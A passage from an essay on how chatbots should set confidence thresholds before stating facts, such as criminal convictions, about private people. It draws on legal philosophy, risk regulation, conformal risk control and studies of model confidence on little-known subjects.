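Kaplow goes further, arguing that courts exist largely to deter harmful acts without discouraging harmless ones, and that an error ratio measures neither effect. If police ticketed parked cars at random and a coin flip decided whether each ticket stood, drivers would gain nothing by paying the meter. Nobody would pay, so every ticket that stood would be deserved. The ratio of correct to mistaken penalties would be perfect, even though the system would be useless as a deterrent. A stricter standard of proof can even increase the number of innocent people punished, if weaker deterrence leads to more crimes, more investigations and so more innocent suspects.

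Ratios also depend on which cases come in. Kaplow observes that police could lower a court's error rate by rounding up unlikely suspects whom the court would nearly always release. A chatbot developer could unintentionally do much the same. If 10 of 100 answers about private people are wrong, adding 900 correct answers about celebrities cuts selective risk from 10% to 1% without making any private person safer.

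Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as approving a drug, separately from punishment for past acts. For decisions about future conduct, the decision-maker should weigh the benefits and harms of each outcome by their probabilities, as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. The landlord is deciding about a future tenancy, so the threshold formula mostly still holds despite the objection. However, if landlords learn that the system accuses only when it is 95% sure, they may stop checking court records. There would be fewer false accusations, but each would do more harm, and a developer who had estimated h while landlords still checked would have set the threshold too low.

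### Limits on the risk to one person

All of these approaches let many small gains outweigh one large loss. Suppose 1,000 users ask about the same applicant and the system is wrong 2% of the time, making about 20 false statements about that person. If all of them are accusations, the applicant loses 360 and the users gain 960 between them. Answering produces a net gain, even though the applicant bears the whole loss and each user gains less than 1.

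Some philosophers reject that sum because no single user has a complaint nearly as strong as the applicant's. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes one such view, on which people should follow principles that favour whoever has the strongest individual claim, judged by what each person can expect in advance. With one question, the applicant's expected loss is weighed against one landlord's expected gain, and the threshold is still 0.95. If n landlords each ask a question about the same applicant, the applicant's expected loss is n times as large, but each landlord's expected gain stays the same. The cost formula would leave the threshold at 0.95, but on this view and these figures it becomes (1 + 18n) ÷ (2 + 18n), which is about 0.995 for ten questions and 0.99994 for 1,000.

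Some people will find that result too strict, since 1,000 landlords lose an answer that is 98% likely to be right. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* criticises the view from the other direction, arguing that contractualists should judge claims by how people actually fare. But someone will eventually be falsely accused, and that person's loss of 18 always exceeds one landlord's gain of 1, so the system could hardly ever accuse anyone unless claims count for less when the harm is unlikely. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* suggests a way to develop such a discount and defends giving priority to identified victims over statistical ones.

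That priority is hard to apply to a chatbot because the landlord knows the applicant's name, but the developer who set the threshold months earlier saw only an error rate. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that societies spend far more per life on rescuing trapped miners than on prevention, and finds the difference hard to justify because the suffering is the same. If he is right, w shouldn't fall merely because the developer doesn't know whom the errors will hurt.

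A simpler way to protect individuals is to cap the risk to any one person. British safety regulation combines a cap with the weighing of costs. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes unacceptable risks, broadly acceptable risks, and a range between them where risks are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. Risktec, a safety consultancy, says the usual upper limits in hazardous industries are a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. A landlord who chose to use the chatbot resembles the workers, while an applicant, who did not choose it, resembles the public, whose limit is ten times stricter.

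An equivalent rule for chatbots might allow no more than one expected false accusation a year about any private person. With 1,000 questions a year, each answer would need to be 99.9% likely to be correct. The rule has to specify whether it limits the expected number of false accusations or the chance of making any. If the system generates each answer afresh, a 2% error rate makes at least one false accusation almost certain. If it repeats one stored answer, it has a 98% chance of making none and a 2% chance of making 1,000. The average is 20 either way, but the second system would do better under a limit on the chance of any false accusation, even though it does far more damage when it is wrong. The developer would also have to count questions about each named person, which creates a privacy problem.

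The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a limit, and that it is implausible to set one without considering benefits. The British scheme partly answers the second objection by weighing costs when the risk is below the limit. The first objection still stands, because there is no better basis for a limit of one false accusation a year than for a limit of two. A limit makes most sense as an extra safeguard for people who are asked about often, while the ordinary threshold is enough for everyone else.

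### The case against a high threshold

With a high threshold, an AI system withholds true information. In the invented table of ten landlords, a threshold of 90% blocks four wrong answers and three correct ones. Lawyers fear that more true information would be lost if companies became liable for negligent errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* predicts that companies would limit output naming real people, including public officials, because an AI probably can't reliably tell officials from private figures. According to the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI*, a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it, but an AI developer can't and would have to use blunt tools.

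These are good arguments against blocking names outright. They are weaker against a threshold that varies with the claim, because the system could still give an official's voting record while withholding a doubtful claim that the official was convicted of a crime. If accurate answers benefit the public, that benefit should count in the formula as a gain to third parties, which lowers the threshold, but it doesn't justify setting w to zero. The Volokh Conspiracy calls negligence liability a hard call, and quotes Justice White's reply that other businesses must pay for the damage they cause "as a cost of doing business".

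Caution can also shield people who have done wrong. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012) argues that it is short-sighted to consider only false convictions, without comparing them with the risk of becoming a victim of crime. The landlord's neighbours could object to silence on the same grounds. Landlords can still check the public record after an abstention, but some won't. Suppose that silence about a real conviction causes a total loss of 3 across everyone affected, instead of 1, and the other losses in the two-threshold example stay the same. The threshold for saying "yes" then falls from 0.95 to 0.86. The argument justifies a lower threshold, but one still well above the user-only figure of 0.50.

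The objection that declining is paternalistic, because adults can judge a doubtful answer for themselves, is weaker when the system is protecting someone other than the landlord using it. The developer could let landlords decide how much their own losses count, but this would change little. For a landlord who didn't mind being misled at all (u = 0), the threshold would still be 0.947.

### Who should set the threshold

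Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, then looking for ethically problematic combinations. In the landlord's case, the user and the provider would benefit from answers, while the applicant would bear much of the risk.

| Who decides | What they know best | Why they might choose badly |
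|---|---|---|
| User | The purpose of the question | Bears none of the applicant's loss |
| Provider | Error rates and the number of questions | Earns money from answers |
| Regulator | Complaints and harms across providers | Has to set general rules with little knowledge of each case |
| Affected person | The truth about their record and the harm of an error | Bears none of the user's loss from silence |

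Users have a reason to understate h. A landlord who puts the applicant's loss at 2 instead of 18 lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75, and the system can't easily check the figure or the stated purpose. The system could safely let users raise the threshold for accusations, but not lower it.

The provider has to apply the threshold and is the only party that can measure how often the system is wrong. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that providers should generally decide what to publish or refuse, while users and competitors reward or punish those choices in the market and defamation law still applies. Market pressure may work well for errors that users notice and are harmed by, but it does little to protect applicants, who aren't the customers here.

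A regulator has less reason to favour either side, and can set the rule in advance. In *Santosky v. Kramer*, which DeKay quotes, the US Supreme Court rejected case-by-case standards of proof because the parties need to know at the outset how the risk of error will be allocated. The regulator should probably state that rule as a number. Pi and colleagues describe a mock-jury experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton in which jurors heard one of three standards of proof. When the standards were defined as probabilities, verdicts against the defendant fell from 66% to 31% as the standard became stricter. When they were defined in words, those verdicts rose from 31% to 43%, though the differences weren't statistically significant. An instruction to "take special care with claims about real people" could be as hard to apply as the verbal definitions.

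Affected people shouldn't set the threshold alone, since many would choose silence about every conviction, true or false. If they could opt out through a register, and people with convictions were the most likely to join, the system's silence would itself suggest guilt. Affected people are much better placed to correct mistakes than to set the threshold, provided they can find the mistakes. Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, propose that providers warn users about false output and keep search records for a limited time to help claimants prove harm. In return, the law would leave "breathing space" for errors and treat providers who comply as distributors of information. But when a landlord asks about an applicant, the warning reaches only the landlord, and the records help only an applicant who already suspects that a chatbot's answer led to their rejection.

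The most workable division of responsibility is for a regulator to set a minimum threshold for accusations against private people and for providers to show that their systems meet it. Users could then ask for more caution, and affected people could submit corrections.

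## Setting the threshold from data: risk-coverage curves and error guarantees

People who disagree about how harmful a false accusation is may still agree on how many errors to allow. A regulator could require that no more than 2.5% of a chatbot's answers about people be wrong, and leave the developer to find the threshold that lets the chatbot answer the most questions within that limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener set out this aim in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), and Geifman and El-Yaniv later pursued it for neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*.

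### Building and reading the curve

The developer needs test questions with known answers. Suppose staff have checked the court records of 1,000 people, and the system answers one question about each person, even when it would normally decline. Staff mark each answer right or wrong and sort the answers by the system's confidence. For each possible threshold, they count the answers above it and how many of those are wrong. Here are some invented results:

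| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Upper bound on true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 30 | 75% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12.0% | 13.8% |

These figures form the risk-coverage curve. The developer looks for the point on it with the highest coverage that is still within the limit. If we ignore the last column for now, a 2.5% limit gives a threshold of 0.90 and 60% coverage.

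Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 100 answers, of which 7 are wrong. The people those answers are about face a 7% error rate, although selective risk is only 2%. "95% accurate" can therefore mean either that every answer is at least 95% likely to be correct, or that at most 5% of all the answers given are wrong. The first meaning requires a threshold of 0.95, which here produces a selective risk of 1%. The second would allow a threshold of 0.80, and the least certain answers would have about a one in five chance of being wrong. A regulator who wants the 0.95 threshold calculated for the landlord's case has to specify the first meaning.

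### From a measured error rate to a guarantee

Twelve errors in 600 answers is 2%, but the developer may have been lucky with the sample. To allow for this, the last column of the table gives the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. For the 0.90 threshold that rate is 3.2%, so the developer can't yet promise an error rate of 2.5% or less. The 0.95 threshold meets that limit, but its coverage is 10 points lower.

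Geifman and El-Yaniv automated this choice. Their procedure sorts the test answers by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle and calculates the upper bound. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure tries a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise it tries a higher one, halving the range each time. With 5,000 test answers this takes 13 steps. At each step the bound could, by chance, fall below the true error rate, so they divide the permitted chance of failure equally among the steps.

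They tested the procedure on image recognition, allowing a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, they could guarantee an error rate below 1% while labelling 79% of the test images. On the much harder ImageNet, a 2% limit reduced coverage to 23% with one network and 26% with a better one. As with any threshold picked from a measured curve, poorly calibrated confidence scores do no harm, but scores that rank the answers poorly lower coverage.

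Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that selective risk can go down as well as up when the threshold falls, so the halving search may end at a threshold that doesn't meet the limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, instead starts from the strictest threshold, loosens it one step at a time and stops at the first failure. Testing in this order also removes the need to divide the failure chance among the thresholds. In the table, 0.99 and 0.95 pass and 0.90 fails, so the developer would use 0.95.

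A system may have to abstain often to meet a strict error limit. If it is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the limit is α, Kotte shows that it must abstain on at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of them. With a 30% error rate and a 2.5% limit, it must abstain on at least 28% of questions, even if every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one. Real confidence scores don't separate right and wrong answers that well, so the system must abstain on more.

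An error limit of zero is even harder to meet. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a system that answers only when every candidate rule that fits its training examples gives the same answer. It never errs if one of the candidate rules is perfect. With a finite number of candidate rules and enough examples, it can still answer most questions. With infinitely many, as in ordinary linear classifiers, it sometimes has to decline every question. A chatbot that must never make a false accusation might similarly have to avoid making any accusations.

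### The price in labelled data

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% when n is 299. The developer therefore needs 299 test answers with no errors, or 473 if one is wrong. With no errors, showing that the rate is below 5% requires 59 answers, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. A rate of 0.1% is needed to limit false accusations to an average of one a year for a person who is the subject of 1,000 questions a year.

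The developer needs more than 299 questions because only answers above the threshold count. At 30% coverage, getting 299 answers takes about 1,000 questions. A good system can also fail the test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error.

The developer needs a separate set of error-free answers for each group that requires its own guarantee. Ten groups require 2,990 error-free answers in total, or 5,280 if the developer wants 95% confidence that all ten guarantees hold at once.

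The answers also have to be independent. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) had five models answer the same questions about medical images. When they treated the five answers to each question as separate evidence, one confidence score seemed good enough to release 26.9% of answers within a 20% error limit, but the threshold they set this way exceeded that limit on new questions. When they counted each question once, the share fell to 6.0%. Ten questions about one applicant are likewise closer to one test than to ten, because mistaking that applicant for someone else can make every answer wrong. For a chatbot, the natural unit to count is therefore the person.

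Khanmohammadi and colleagues also found that modest amounts of data help little when the underlying system is weak. Their models answered between 31% and 72% of questions correctly, and no method could certify a 5% error limit. Thresholds chosen from the measured error rate, without a safety margin, exceeded the 20% error limit on new questions in 14 of 36 cases, compared with 1 of 20 for certified thresholds.

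Using some of the labels to improve the confidence scores can raise certified coverage more than using them all to set the threshold. With 1,000 labelled questions from one dataset, using half to retrain a confidence estimator raised certified coverage across the five models from 6.8% to 37.6%. With 500 labels, however, retraining cut one model's coverage from 48.7% to 5.1%, because too few labels remained to certify the threshold. More accurate models should do much better, but certifying an error rate of at most 1% still takes 299 error-free answers.

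### Conformal risk control

A method called conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee that needs less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss for each question, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. The developer runs the system on a calibration set of questions with known answers, then adds one imaginary question with the worst possible loss. The threshold is the lowest one that keeps the average loss within the limit. With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 2.5%, the calculation is:

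(errors + 1) ÷ 1,000 ≤ 0.025

So the system may make at most 24 errors on the calibration set.

This works because the next real question, if it comes from the same source as the 999, is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000. A threshold that keeps the average loss across all 1,000 within the limit therefore also keeps the expected loss on the new question within it. The developer doesn't know the new question's loss, so they assume the largest possible loss, which can only make the threshold stricter. This last step requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

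Selective risk doesn't meet that requirement, as the table of ten landlords showed, so when Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied the method to language models, they limited wrong answers as a share of all questions. They took one reply from Google's Gemini Pro, sampled ten more, and measured confidence by how many agreed with the first. The method kept errors within the limit on two sets of questions. They acknowledge that agreement can't reveal an error when the model always gives the same wrong answer.

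The error rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated over the answers given or over all questions. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets a quarter of those answers wrong makes errors on only 2.5% of all questions. A landlord who receives an answer cares about the one in four. For applicants as a whole, the share of all questions is more useful because it determines how many false statements the system makes per 1,000 questions. A regulator could reasonably limit both. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that can rise as the system becomes more cautious, provided that the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable, meaning roughly that one extra example changes the result little.

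The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound keeps the probability of this below a stated level.

Both approaches assume that future questions resemble the test questions. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another, the error limit did not hold in 14 of 16 cases. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, calibrated a confidence filter for the open model Qwen3-14B on one set of trivia questions. On a second set, with points deducted for errors, the filter scored worse than never answering. A chatbot developer could easily have the same problem if the test questions are about the people whose records are easiest to check, since those may be the people with the most written about them.

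Adjusting the threshold during use is difficult because the developer has to learn which answers were wrong, and applicants seldom know what the chatbot told the landlord. The developer would need to regularly audit a sample of the applicants landlords actually asked about, and to use a threshold that it can change afterwards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* notes that a threshold applied outside the model can be changed at any time, whereas training a model to abstain fixes its coverage. This flexibility needn't reduce accuracy. At equal coverage, the paper's method, which uses an outside threshold, had an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than those of three training methods.

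### How an average can fail the absent person

Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions under a 2.5% limit.

| Subject of the question | Answers | Error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Little-known people | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2.45% | 245 |

The system meets the limit, although three in ten of its answers about little-known people are wrong. Answers about these people make up 5% of all answers and 61% of the errors. The system also meets the limit only for this mix of questions. If the share of answers about little-known people rose to 10%, the overall error rate would rise to 3.9% without any change in the system.

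*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with three small open models on multiple-choice tests. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found a related problem in biographies. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, write about 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, then split each biography into claims and removed the least certain ones. When the guarantee held only on average, the chance that too many false claims remained varied with how often people viewed the subject's page. The applicant presumably has no Wikipedia page, unlike even the people in the study whose pages were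 viewed least.

An average error rate can also hide a high rate of false accusations. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 have convictions. The system reports 40 of the convictions, misses 10, and wrongly accuses 10 of the 950 people with clean records. That is 20 errors in 1,000 answers, or 2%, which is within the limit. But 10 of the system's 50 accusations are false. A limit meant to protect applicants should therefore apply to accusations separately.

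Raising the threshold for everyone may not help the group with the lowest accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five datasets of images and text. As the systems abstained more, average accuracy improved on all five, but accuracy in the worst group rose less or fell. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell.

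This happened because the worst groups had unusually many confident errors. Something similar could happen to people who, like Ashley MacIsaac, share a name with an offender. Suppose a system answers 100 questions about such people. In 20 answers it mistakes the person for the offender, each time with 98% confidence. The other 80 answers are right, but only 30 of them have more than 95% confidence. Without a threshold, 20% of the answers are wrong. A threshold of 0.95 removes 50 correct answers and no wrong ones, so 40% of the remaining answers are wrong.

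Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained the systems to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstention then improved accuracy for each group. In the namesake example, the equivalent would be to make the system better at telling people apart before relying on a threshold.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The direct remedy is to certify a threshold for each group. Salem and colleagues did this on one of their tests and saw no violations in 500 trials for two of the three models, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the models either abstained on everything or, in one case, still exceeded the limit for some group. Cherian and colleagues kept the error rate near its target at every level of page views by retaining more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

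Salem and colleagues don't set a separate threshold for groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples and apply a broader group's threshold instead. That is a poor default for accusations, because the people with the least data would get the threshold that fits them worst. Abstaining would be safer, since even with 30 error-free answers, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 9.5%.

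The developer also has to decide which groups to use. Fame is a natural choice here, perhaps measured by how many independent web pages mention the person. In police face searches, the concern is error rates by race and sex. A group's average error rate can still hide a higher rate in a subgroup. Dividing people ever more finely doesn't solve this because, as Cherian and colleagues note, an exact guarantee for every individual case is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

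Group thresholds can also be adjusted to benefit the user rather than the person an error would harm. Cherian and colleagues' method can lower the promised accuracy when a strict filter would delete too much. In a reply about shingles vaccines, a 90% guarantee removed almost all of the text, so they reduced it to 63%. This may suit a user who sees the lower figure and can allow for it, but an applicant judged on an AI's answer can't do that. They also mention demanding more certainty when the stakes are high, and accusations are a good candidate for this.

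### Weighting errors by harm

Conformal risk control also lets the developer weight errors by harm, because the loss can be any bounded number. Take the earlier figures of 20 for a false accusation and 4 for a false clearance, and suppose the limit is an average loss of 0.1 per question. With 999 calibration questions, the rule becomes:

(total loss + 20) ÷ 1,000 ≤ 0.1

The total can be at most 80, which allows four false accusations, twenty false clearances or some mixture. The imaginary extra question now counts as a false accusation, so severe harms require more data. With 199 calibration questions, the extra question would use up the whole allowance, so a single error of either kind would break the limit. Abstentions must count as zero, because otherwise the loss could rise as the system became more cautious. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes takes account of the landlord's interest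 in getting an answer.

Weighting errors by severity reopens the dispute over how harmful each error is, which an error limit was supposed to avoid. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes limiting the chance of an error above a chosen severity instead. A regulator might allow errors of any kind in 5% of answers but false claims of a crime in only 0.1%. People would have to agree on which errors are serious, but not on how many wrong dates are as harmful as one false claim of a crime.

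Severity needs to be measured separately because the error rate is a poor guide to it. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the severity of errors in 21 open models' answers to 10,000 questions, on a scale from 0 to 4. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how severe their errors were, and error rates left 64.5% of the variation in severity between models unexplained. Most mild errors came from retrieving the wrong fact, while 39% of severe ones were fabrications. A developer who replaces one model with another of equal accuracy should therefore test again for serious errors. If the limit is 0.1%, the new model must give another 2,995 answers without a serious error.

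## Measurements of model confidence on little-known people and facts

Thresholds and error guarantees both depend on the system's confidence scores. Those scores are likely to be least reliable for people who, like the applicant, appear on very few web pages.

### Why rare facts cause errors

A language model first learns to imitate a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's date of birth from other people's.

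Their result depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays and 100 million examples, the terms in E and N subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

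The intuition comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears once, about 20% of future questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A model that imitates its training text answers those questions as readily as the others, but it can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones, so it gets nearly all of them wrong.

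To prove this, Kalai and colleagues turn writing into a task of sorting true statements from false ones. The task mixes equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and the model counts as accepting any statement it gives more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus small corrections. For birthdays that never appeared in the training data, the model sorts no better than chance, so its error rate when writing is close to 100%.

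For a yes/no question, the theorem gives no useful bound because there is only one wrong answer, so the second term subtracts 2 from a rate that can't exceed 1. A model with no information about an applicant could answer "no" to the question about convictions and usually be right. "What was he convicted of?" is closer to the birthday case because it has many possible wrong answers. The theorem also covers only models that have had no further training after pretraining. Developers can then train a model to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues point out that a system which answered from a fixed database and declined everything else would never hallucinate (make up false statements).

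In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues, and separately Mallen and colleagues with a question set called PopQA, found that models answered correctly more often when the relevant knowledge was more common in text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the likely causes. A rare fact changes the model only slightly during training, and later changes from common facts can overwrite it. Training also often favors a typical prediction, such as that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, over a true one. Finally, the software that divides text into units breaks unusual names into many fragments, which makes them harder to learn.

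Field (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence a model. Models trained this way made up more false facts instead of simply leaving out the rare facts they had failed to learn. A developer who uses this training to protect applicants' privacy could therefore increase the risk of false statements about them, unless the model also learns to abstain.

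### When the wrong answer is the famous one

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives the example of a model that was 93% confident that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, had received a 2010 engineering award that actually went to Michio Sugeno.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for this pattern in about 26,000 questions on who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured each answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on it, and its association with the subject of the question by how many Wikipedia articles mention both. The six models they tested, which included GPT-3.5 and several small open models, are now old.

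GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the type of question. The effect was strongest for birthplaces, where the typical wrong city had pages in 186 languages and the typical right one in 75. Only 13% of the wrong cities were distinct, so the model was repeating the same few places. For films, the typical wrong director was less well known than the right one, with pages in 5 languages against 21. The tendency to give famous answers is therefore common but not universal, and it seems strongest where the model has the least knowledge.

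Among wrong answers about films and songs, the models were also more confident when Wikipedia often mentioned the answer alongside the subject of the question. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after allowing for the other popularity measures. The correlation did not weaken in larger versions of the same model. For birthplaces it was close to zero, perhaps because few articles mention both a given player and a given city. Ni and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and that they could only estimate what the models had seen in training.

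They didn't test people who share a name, but the same tendency could lead a model to merge two of them. Suppose the applicant has the same name as a man whose fraud trial made national news. The training data might contain thousands of sentences that connect the name with fraud, and three pages that connect it with the applicant's amateur football club. If asked about the name, the model is likely to mention the fraud conviction with high confidence. That confidence reflects how strongly the text links the name to the crime, and is almost no evidence of whether the applicant is the man who committed it.

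Even a well-known person can be confused with someone else, as when Google's summary attributed another man's criminal convictions to the musician Ashley MacIsaac. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) describes more generally how models may make up attributes for rarely mentioned people when there is too little context to tell them apart from others.

### Confidence that doesn't fall with accuracy

A threshold could still protect the applicant if the model's confidence dropped whenever it dealt with unfamiliar subjects, but confidence barely dropped in an August 2026 study. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four language models to recommend films, local businesses and toys. Each model received a user's 30 most recent choices, suggested ten more items and rated its confidence in them from 0 to 100. Ravikumar checked whether the items existed in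 the relevant catalogue.

Between 0.6% and 2.7% of suggestions for films, which people write about often, were not in the catalogue, compared with 49% to 61% for toys sold on Amazon. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 throughout, so all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

The gap widened for rarer toys. Among users whose next choice was a relatively popular toy, 52.1% of Mistral Large's suggestions were real, compared with 28.2% among users whose next choice was a rarer toy, while the model's confidence hardly changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of real suggestions fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. These groups divide users by how common their tastes are, which only roughly separates common suggestions from rare ones.

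Ravikumar then used a conformal method to discard the suggestions with the lowest confidence. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and strictness, the largest reduction in false items was 1.65 percentage points and the median was 0.02. In 18 of the 48, the remaining suggestions were slightly worse than the full set. When confidence is unrelated to accuracy, a stricter threshold makes the system answer less often without making it more reliable.

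The recommendations were for toys and shops, and inventing a toy is a different failure from accusing a tenant. The models also had no access to the catalogues. Part of the problem was the question, which Ravikumar thinks the models answered by rating how good each recommendation was, not how likely the item was to exist. When a revised prompt focused on the catalogue, the share of false businesses suggested by Llama 3.3 fell from 12.9% to 1.5%. A chatbot that reports 95% confidence in an answer about an applicant might similarly be rating how well the answer reads. Asking "How likely is it that this conviction belongs to this particular person?" would at least address the right uncertainty.

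The study also shows that a test can easily miss errors. In a sample of toy suggestions, a common text-matching program judged 93.8% to be in the catalogue, but a person checking the same items found only 48.9%, because the program too often treated similar names as the same product. A test of answers about people could go wrong in the same way if the grader marks a conviction as correct when it belongs to someone else with the applicant's name.

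### How current models do

Few tests cover people who are not famous, partly because testers rarely know the truth about them. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, avoided this problem in *MonperrusBench* (2026) by asking each model for his own biography and counting the false statements himself. He gives the number of models as 29, though his full ranking has 33 entries.

Thirteen of the 33 models made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro made four, Grok 4 made nine, and a small open model from OpenAI made at least ten. Newer models weren't always better: GPT-4o-mini made none, while the later o4-mini made seven. The errors were false but plausible details about an academic, such as the wrong university, the wrong doctoral supervisor or an award he never won.

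The results are encouraging, but they come from one person and one prompt. Monperrus chose himself partly because he knows of nobody else with his name, which rules out the kind of mistake that put MacIsaac's concert at risk. He also has a publication record, so models have far more information about him than they would about the applicant. The longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest, and a short reply has fewer chances to be wrong. He did not record the models' confidence, so the test can't show whether a confidence threshold would have removed the errors.

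*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a much larger test of how often models guess when they don't know. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Models have no web access and are told to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The penalty for an error is therefore 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.50.

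The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it abstained on or answered partly correctly. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Selective risk, the share of wrong answers among the answers given, can be very different. If a model answers 10% of the questions correctly, answers 4% of the rest wrongly and abstains on the others, its hallucination rate is 4%, but more than a quarter of its answers are wrong.

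The next table uses the 2025 launch results and the results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, and the last column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (best net score in 2025) | 36% | 31% | 46% |
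| Claude Fable 5.1 (highest accuracy in v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (best net score in v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 7% |

In a year, the error rate of the leading model's answers fell from nearly half to about 7%, even though the questions had become harder. But models that know more are not always more cautious. When Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it knew more than its predecessor but also guessed more. Its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the extra guessing cancelled out the gain in knowledge in its net score. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but would be much safer for the applicant, if the results carry over to questions about people. They may not, because the questions come from authoritative publications, which seldom mention private people.

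### Comparing the signals of confidence

The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the model how sure it is. A developer can also use token probabilities, the probabilities that the model gives to each piece of text as it writes, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Ni and colleagues compared these methods and added a fourth signal, the popularity of the question's subject and of the answer.

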